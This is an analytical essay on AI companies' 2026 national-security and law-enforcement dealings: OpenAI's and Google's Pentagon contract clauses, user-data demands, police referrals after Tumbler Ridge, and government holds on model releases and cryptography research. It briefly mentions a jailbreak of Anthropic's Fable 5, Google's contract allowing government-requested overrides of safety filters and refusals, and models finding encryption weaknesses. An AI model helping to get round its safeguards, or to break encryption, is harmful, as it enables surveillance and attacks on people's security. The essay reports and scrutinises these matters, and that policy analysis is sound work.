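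On February 9, 2026, OpenAI put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which serves about three million Pentagon staff, as it announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The agreement for classified networks followed less than three weeks later.

### The published clauses

OpenAI has released only excerpts of the contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clauses after it mostly restate existing rules, though they sound like limits.

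The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is a 2023 Pentagon directive, which requires testing and review but does not ban autonomous weapons. If the policy lets a weapon choose its own targets, this clause does too.

On surveillance, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, the National Security Act and Executive Order 12333. It may not conduct "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The last five words seem to limit the ban to what those authorities already forbid. Executive Order 12333, which involves no court, is a particularly weak safeguard. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that the NSA has relied on the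 order for several programmes that gathered data on millions of people.

OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws as they stood when it was signed, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. It gives the date of the weapons directive but cites the surveillance laws by the year Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended them many times since. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, saw nothing in the text that would stop the Pentagon from changing its own policies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

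The deal angered many customers and some of OpenAI's own staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework it. He told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop*. On March 2 the company published two new clauses. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon states that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially.

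OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This could be the most important of the changes, because those agencies do most of the Pentagon's large-scale surveillance. But OpenAI did not publish any contract language for the exclusion. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Alan Rozenshtein said that a real exclusion would be in the contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that it was there. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

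Even a binding exclusion would leave gaps. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, and its contract with OpenAI was active when the company made the announcement. Laperruque asked whether the NSA could get another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. The exclusion may not be permanent either. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that week that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place".

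### An analyst with purchased location data

A hypothetical request shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an analyst at a military command has a file, bought from a data broker, that records where millions of phones went over a month. Each line gives a phone's advertising number, a time and a position, but no name. She asks the model to combine the file with property records and list the Americans who attended a protest outside a base, with their home addresses. The house where a phone spends every night is usually enough to identify its owner. Doing this by hand for thousands of people would take a large team, and Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that the need for so much labor used to be the strongest check on this kind of surveillance.

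American agencies regard buying the data as lawful. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but no court has decided whether that applies to data sold on the open market. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' phone locations with its lawyers' approval. But Mulligan told a member of the public that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept cited a declassified 2022 report on the government's purchases to show that she was wrong about the Pentagon's view of the law.

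The first version of the contract would probably have allowed the analyst's request. The Pentagon considers the purpose lawful, and it could argue that data anyone can buy is not "private information". With written rules about who could open the file, it could also argue that the monitoring was not "unconstrained". Axios also thought the first wording left purchased location, browsing and financial data available for use.

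The amendment is an improvement. It mentions commercially acquired data, and picking out Americans who went to a protest looks like deliberate tracking, so the analyst would probably breach the contract if she made her request in those terms.

Now suppose she asks the model to search the whole file for travel patterns typical of foreign spies. The model would have to examine every American's movements, but the Pentagon could say it intended only to find foreigners. The government uses similar reasoning under Section 702, calling its collection of Americans' messages incidental. Laperruque gives a real example: US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one percent of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could still say it had not intentionally tracked any of them.

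The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting information, so searching data it already holds does not count. The new clause mentions the "use" of purchased data, which weakens that argument. But the published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring", and an analyst who ran a single search could say she had done neither.

The critics seem right that the amended contract would do little to prevent a broad search with a foreign purpose. The Pentagon would also interpret the contract first, usually in secret. Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

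### Safeguards outside the contract

OpenAI says it doesn't rely on the contract alone. It provides its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on drones or other devices in the field. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the training, filters and monitoring around the model), which it says lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects the limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help officials use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

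If these safeguards work as described, OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do. The safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. Government lawyers argued that a supplier able to change its model might endanger military operations, yet OpenAI openly says it can update the filters on a classified system.

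But each safeguard has limits. Keeping the model off drones doesn't restrict the analyst, who would use a cloud service anyway, and a model in a data centre can still help choose targets. A filter can check her request and perhaps the file, but it may not be able to determine whether the phones belong to Americans or what legal authority she has. It is also unclear which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something lawful.

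One job of OpenAI's security-cleared engineers is to make the system more useful. The February 27 contract amendment allows OpenAI to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before The Intercept received the document.

The Pentagon also wanted a model that would seldom refuse its requests. A contract document the government released called for "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the company rejected the language. It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever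 agreed to it, but the company could settle the question by publishing the final text.

### OpenAI's July 2026 policy

On July 8, OpenAI published principles for its national security work, including its existing work for the Pentagon. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, helped draft them, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight.

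The policy defines domestic surveillance more carefully than the contract excerpts do. It rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", so the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by saying it was only analysing data it already held. It also rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, which would cover our analyst if she meant to punish the protesters. It protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign visitors. But it may still allow a programme that officials have authorised and set some rules for. It also does not protect people abroad from foreign surveillance or exclude intelligence operations in general.

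The July policy is looser in two places than what OpenAI said in February. In February, the company promised "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The July text allows some such systems if people make informed decisions about the types of target, the area and the duration, and it "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". OpenAI had also said it would verify for itself that the Pentagon respected its limits, but the July principles mention sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". OpenAI says the February restrictions are consistent with the new policy.

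OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help government oversight bodies examine officials' use of AI. The support may eventually help inspectors and legislators, but it does not give OpenAI a way to enforce its own terms.

OpenAI has expanded its defensive cybersecurity work with allied governments. In November it gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO staff build and deploy AI agents in an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). OpenAI does not appear to have announced an agreement with the NSA or another American intelligence agency by early December, though it might not be free to announce a classified one.

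### Google, from Project Maven to classified networks

Google changed its position more slowly. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After employees learned of the work in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a petition against it and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which was reportedly worth at least $9 million. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Palantir and other contractors took over the Maven work.

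Google removed both promises in February 2025. Its new principles call for appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement but has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who writes as turntrout, objected in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that this contradicted the announcement. Turner is right about the text, because Google replaced specific promises with general ones.

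On April 27, 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". One clause adds that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee, and that neither is an intended use. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

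In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, explained that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation. Google's contract reportedly also requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If Gemini refused to process the analyst's location file, the Pentagon could ask Google to help override the refusal. OpenAI says it kept control of its equivalent filters. On the published evidence, Google therefore accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, although neither company has released its full contract.

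Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the company still believed AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may sincerely believe this, but the contract gives the company little power to act on that belief.

Other large companies accepted similar language. xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks before Google did. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Meta was not among them, but in November 2024 it opened its downloadable Llama models to American defence and intelligence agencies, which can run the models on their own computers without Meta seeing how they use them.

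### Project Nimbus

Google had already accepted limits on its control in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it and Amazon won in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The contract bars both companies from shutting off their services or denying them to particular parts of the government, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Microsoft had no such obligation when it disabled some of the services Unit 8200 used. Google says Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence.

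In October 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported a stranger term, citing leaked Israeli documents. If a foreign court ordered either company to hand over Israeli data in secret, the company was to alert Israel through a coded payment. The amount would identify the country by its telephone dialling code, with 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If even that would break the gag order, the company was to pay 100,000 shekels.

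Google rejected any suggestion that it evaded its legal obligations, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around binding confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry denied that it required companies to break the law. The reporting did not show that either company ever made such a payment, so it is evidence of what Israel wanted and may have obtained in writing. An American company that sent the signal would risk contempt of court at home, so it is doubtful that either would have sent it.

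### Staff influence in 2018 and 2026

Google's employees opposed the 2026 agreement much as they had opposed Maven. Before the deal, more than 600 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number of signatures later reached about 1,000. Over 100 staff urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to reject any contract that crossed their limits on surveillance and weapons. Dean had written publicly in February that mass surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the Pentagon's use of Google's AI, but says senior policy staff never answered him. He wrote in an essay for Transformer that he learned of the deal from a group chat.

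Staff kept protesting after the deal. DeepMind employees in Britain began trying to unionise in May, Nolan (2026) reported. A Google director resigned in June, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026), and Turner left that summer. Dean left later, and Turner added a note to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) saying that Dean had honoured a pledge by leaving. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Google, which has kept the deal, replied that it reviewed all its public-sector contracts against its AI principles and prohibited retaliation against staff who raised concerns.

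In 2018, Maven was a small contract for one purpose, and Google could drop it without losing much. By 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same broad terms from the whole industry and had punished Anthropic, the one company that refused. Google's managers could point to that punishment and to the competitors that had already signed.

Employees were also in a weaker position. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that layoffs had made staff easier to ignore, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Nimbus in 2024. The 2026 letter attracted about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition, although Google had more than doubled in size since then.

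Protest still had some effect in 2026. OpenAI kept the contract but added the clause on commercially bought data within days of its announcement, after complaints from staff, customers and outside experts. The employees' influence can't be separated from the threat of losing customers. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its restrictions on what former staff could say. The reversal matters for later cases because much of what the public knows about Google's negotiations came from employees who resigned.

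## How AI companies answer demands for users' conversations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could negotiate over how agencies use their models. They have less freedom when an agency wants customers' conversations with those models, because an investigator with a warrant does not need the company's agreement. The company still decides how much it stores, how closely it reviews each demand, and what it reports to the police without being asked.

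### What an AI company can read

A chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the model needs a prompt in readable form to answer it. Encryption therefore protects the prompt only on its way to the server. Signal can avoid seeing users' messages because it only carries them between people, but users send their prompts to the AI company itself, so it usually receives the full text.

An AI company typically stores the customer's prompts and uploaded files and the AI's answers, along with the customer's name, email address and payment details. A memory feature also carries facts about the customer from one conversation to the next. AI agents, which carry out tasks in other apps, add much more to these records. Under Anthropic's consumer privacy policy from July 2026, anything Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's inputs, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a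 website that compares versions of companies' terms. A warrant to Anthropic could therefore produce copies of emails that investigators would otherwise have sought from Google or Microsoft. The records may also show what Claude did for the user, such as sending messages or changing files.

American investigators seem to need a warrant for the conversations themselves. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers are the contents of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act, the law at issue in Microsoft's Dublin case. Courts have long treated what people type into websites as contents, even though only a computer receives it. A Homeland Security agent cited the act when he sought a warrant for ChatGPT prompts, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied the wording from an old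 template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

This argument has a drawback for users outside the United States. Section 702 uses the warrant rule's definitions of a provider, so a company that meets them can also receive a Section 702 directive.

### The first known warrant for prompts

The Homeland Security warrant became public in October 2025, after a federal court in Maine unsealed it. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported that agents had struggled for a year to identify the person behind a child exploitation site on the dark web. In a chat with an undercover agent, the site's administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies.

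The agents had no name or account to give OpenAI. They asked it to find whoever had entered those prompts and hand over that person's other conversations, contact details and payment data, and OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet.

Lawyers call this a reverse warrant because investigators start with something a person did and ask the company who did it. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought this one was properly limited, since the long, distinctive replies could hardly match more than one account. A broader warrant, such as one for everyone who searched for a particular street address, would be more troubling because it might identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist.

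The case suggests that OpenAI can search its stored conversations for particular text. Its policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which would give it grounds to reject a broad reverse warrant. OpenAI is not publicly known to have received one, but Google's experience suggests that more reverse warrants will come. After Google began complying with warrants for data on everyone who had been near a given place, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

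### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

OpenAI publishes counts of requests for user data for each half-year. Non-content requests are typically subpoenas for names, email addresses and payment records, and content requests are typically warrants for prompts, answers and files.

| Half-year | Non-content requests | Data disclosed | Content requests | Data disclosed | Emergency requests | Data disclosed |
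|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 0 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 620 | not in summary | 146 | not in summary | 28 | not in summary |

OpenAI received a total of 37 requests in the first half of 2024 and 71 in the second. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Content and non-content requests each grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. ChatGPT's audience grew much more slowly, so investigators have probably learned what the company can give them. The numbers are still small for a service of this size. Facebook received more than 130 times as many search warrants in the first half of 2017 as OpenAI received content requests in the first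 half of 2026.

The disclosure rates are weak evidence of OpenAI's willingness to help. Content requests probably succeed more often because a judge has usually approved them, which leaves the company less to object to. A subpoena may exceed the agency's powers or name an account that does not exist. EFF reported that immigration officials have withdrawn some subpoenas to technology companies after users or the companies challenged them. If agencies drafted better requests, OpenAI's rate would rise even if the company were no more willing to help. Like Facebook's and Google's rates, it also doesn't measure how much the company disclosed. OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to nine of the ten emergency requests in late 2025, which could be due to strict reviewers or weak requests.

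Anthropic has received far fewer demands. It provided no data for the one non-content request it received in the second half of 2024, and it received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it provided data for both of its content requests and for 7 of its 20 non-content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority. With only 20 non-content requests, the 35 percent rate could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also generally asks agencies that want a business customer's data to approach the customer first, so its count may omit some demands.

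Both companies must report national security requests in bands. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 requests, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Even the upper limit is far below the 15,000 or more accounts that Microsoft reported were affected by FISA content orders in the first half of 2013, so agencies were not using FISA to collect from OpenAI on anything like that scale. Anthropic reports once a year, after a year's delay, and put its 2024 total at 0 to 99 requests. On that schedule, its figures for 2026, the year of its dispute with the Pentagon, would not appear before the end of 2027.

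### What the written policies promise

OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the contents of conversations, and a subpoena or court order for other data. Its Irish subsidiary, which serves users in most of Europe, requires Irish police to have an order authorised by an Irish judge. Other countries' agencies normally have to go through diplomatic or similar channels, though the policy allows OpenAI to answer some foreign orders directly.

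Anthropic's shorter policy requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant. It does not specify which kind of data requires which, but Anthropic's transparency reports give a search warrant as the example for content. xAI's policy asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which is looser than OpenAI's wording. However, the Stored Communications Act would override a company's policy if the act applies as Pfefferkorn argues.

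OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell users about a demand unless the law forbids it or an exception applies, such as an emergency. OpenAI also promises to notify users once a gag order expires. Notice matters because the user often has the strongest reason to challenge a demand and can't do so without knowing about it.

Both companies will disclose data without legal process in an emergency. OpenAI requires the agency to explain why it has no time to get a warrant and how the data would help prevent death or serious injury. Anthropic's privacy policy has a wider clause, in effect since July 2026, which lets the company share data when it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or to address "fraud or other illegal activity". The January version already allowed disclosures to protect people's safety, so some readers overstated the change when they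 took the new clause as the end of Anthropic's promise to require a subpoena. But "other illegal activity" could cover a great deal, and Anthropic could reassure users by defining it.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI had considered telling the Canadian police but decided not to.

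Software had flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI to alert the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. But the company concluded that the messages did not show the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company had loosened its reporting criteria several months earlier. It could now report a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have reported the killer's first account under the new rules, but it does not seem to have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The company promised to get better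 at detecting returning users and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later, because that would have depended on how the police responded.

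OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company currently looks for signs of harm in users' conversations and behaviour. Software scans for these signs, and trained staff read what it flags. They pass the most serious cases to investigators, who can consult mental health experts. The company notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

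OpenAI made more than 200 such reports in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Police sent it only 28 emergency requests in the first six months of the year. OpenAI has promised a fuller safety report in early 2027. The company gave no baseline for the third-quarter figure, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Outsiders can't judge whether the new threshold is too low without knowing how many conversations OpenAI's staff reviewed or how many reports proved mistaken.

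Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from 2026. On a Friday in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks after that threat, a Florida woman told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later said she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her after Anthropic reported the messages. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary, and she faces a felony charge.

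Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither a threshold for calling the police nor an account of who makes the decision, though he does not think it should have stayed quiet in either case. His criticism seems fair, especially as the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence, but the total gives some idea of how many decisions the company makes without outside review.

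The companies also scan for images of child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes them to police, and Anthropic sent 15,079. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but does not require them to search for it.

### The case for reporting and the case for privacy

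The safety argument for disclosure is that an AI company may be the only one to see a warning, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. If the company reads a detailed threat and only closes the account, the danger remains, and the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did.

A system that looks for rare events in a huge population will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 was planning an attack, and that the software caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people along with the 800 planning attacks. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the mistakes, but only by reading private conversations, and the mistakes they miss may bring armed police to an innocent person's home. People who use a chatbot to work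 through violent or frightening thoughts may stop if they expect their conversations to be read or reported to the police.

Reporting also lets police receive messages that they would have needed a warrant to demand. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a company acting on its own, and the Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose conversations in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If a government ordered companies to scan and report, an American court might treat them as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment, so the system is legal partly because it is voluntary.

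The safety case is convincing for specific threats against people, provided that staff review each one, but much weaker for "illegal activity" in general. That category could include abortion in some American states, and Pfefferkorn has asked whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at abortion, protest or a person's immigration status.

### Designs that limit what the company can read

The simplest protection is to delete conversations quickly, since a company can't hand over what it no longer has. Some AI companies offer business customers contracts that rule out storing prompts after answering them. Consumer services often have a commercial reason to keep data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that the company keeps data for five years if a user lets it train models on their chats.

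Legal demands can also delay deletion. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, and the company had to do so until September.

Confidential computing aims to stop the company from reading a prompt even while the model is answering it. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running there. It then encrypts the prompt so that only that software can open it, and the answer comes back encrypted too.

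In 2024 Apple introduced a system based on similar principles, Private Cloud Compute, for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone. In 2025 Meta announced one for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute. Users must still trust the chip's designer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from supposedly sealed processors. A government could also order the company to change the software, though outsiders might notice if the company has to publish each version. People who run a downloadable model on their own computer avoid these problems, but few home computers can run the most capable models.

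Confidential computing would also prevent the kind of review that OpenAI expanded after Tumbler Ridge, because no employee could read the messages and decide whether to call the police. Software inside the sealed area could still end the conversation or refuse to help plan an attack. A company that adopted confidential computing for its main chatbot would have to defend that choice after the next attack.

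## Government requests to hold back AI models and cryptography research

In nearly all the older cases, agencies wanted companies to hand something over, as police do when they ask for a user's conversations. In 2026 the US government also asked AI companies to hold something back. It restricted two companies' new models in June, and by the autumn the NSA was reportedly asking companies to pause research that could help break encryption. Few of the older cases involved such requests. The FBI objected to Apple's plan for encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple then shelved the plan, perhaps for other reasons. The NSA tried to restrain university cryptographers in the 1970s.

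### The executive order and the June restrictions

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. A company can offer officials a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Officials can use that time to look for dangers, such as the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The process is voluntary, and OpenAI soon agreed to take part. George Osborne, a former British finance minister now at the company, said it was right for democratic governments to have "a big role to play" in how AI is used.

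Ten days after the order, Anthropic disabled access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reports that Anthropic was responding to an export-control directive, which cited "national security authorities" and required the company to suspend access by "any foreign national". Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards.

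The directive was compulsory, unlike the June 2 order. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such a directive could cover a foreign engineer in California as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic seems to have turned the models off for everyone, probably because it had no reliable way to check each customer's nationality. Companies also have limited means of contesting such a directive. The main export-control law, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

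Anthropic obeyed this directive and told customers why, even though it was suing the Pentagon at the time. Its response is some of the best public evidence of how the company handles a legally binding national security demand. By November it was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public, so the directive interrupted its business but did not shut it down.

On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. It had already shown the government what the models could do. The most capable, Sol, was OpenAI's strongest model yet for coding, biology and cybersecurity. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention*, counted this as the second such intervention in two weeks.

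No known law required OpenAI to agree, and the company complained even as it did. It said this kind of process kept the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer systems, and should not "become the long-term default". Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release, which it expected within weeks. It has since begun selling several newer models to the public.

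The request went further than the executive order, which offers officials an early look at a model but, as far as press accounts show, no say over who may buy it. OpenAI received the request two weeks after the government used a binding directive against a competitor. OpenAI might reasonably have expected an order if it refused, so its agreement is weaker evidence of willingness than it would have been without that directive.

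### The NSA's review of unreleased models

The government may have intervened more often than these cases suggest. VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

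VandeHei did not identify the models, and it is unclear what rejection meant in practice. Officials might have told a company not to release a model at all, or asked for better safeguards first. If companies routinely wait for the NSA's approval, the voluntary process works much like licensing. VandeHei thought the NSA had the job because no other federal agency had the staff and skill to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. He also thought its role had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force on advanced AI.

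### From private disclosures to a public warning

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and military networks because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. They told both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

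The NSA then asked the companies to pause the work. Faisal (2026) summarised the *New York Times* story that revealed the request on December 3 in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency wanted any further research left to a small team that coordinated closely with it. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

Meanwhile, rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. On November 30 Anthropic published research on a different subject, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers concluded that the results did not threaten systems in use.

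On December 2 the NSA publicly urged the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break many of the current ones. The NSA revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

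The NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move to the new standards. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called such an NSA warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that "we can't give you all the details yet", according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

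Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. The White House circulated the statement with one from Clayton, who praised the cooperation.

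### Which companies paused

Two reports on December 6 differed over how many companies had paused their research. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was "unclear if all did". A Reuters story, republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had come to a virtual standstill in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *The New York Times* had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

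Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing what their models could do in cryptography before releasing them, saying that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". When Reuters asked OpenAI about the pause, the company referred reporters to that statement and declined to comment further.

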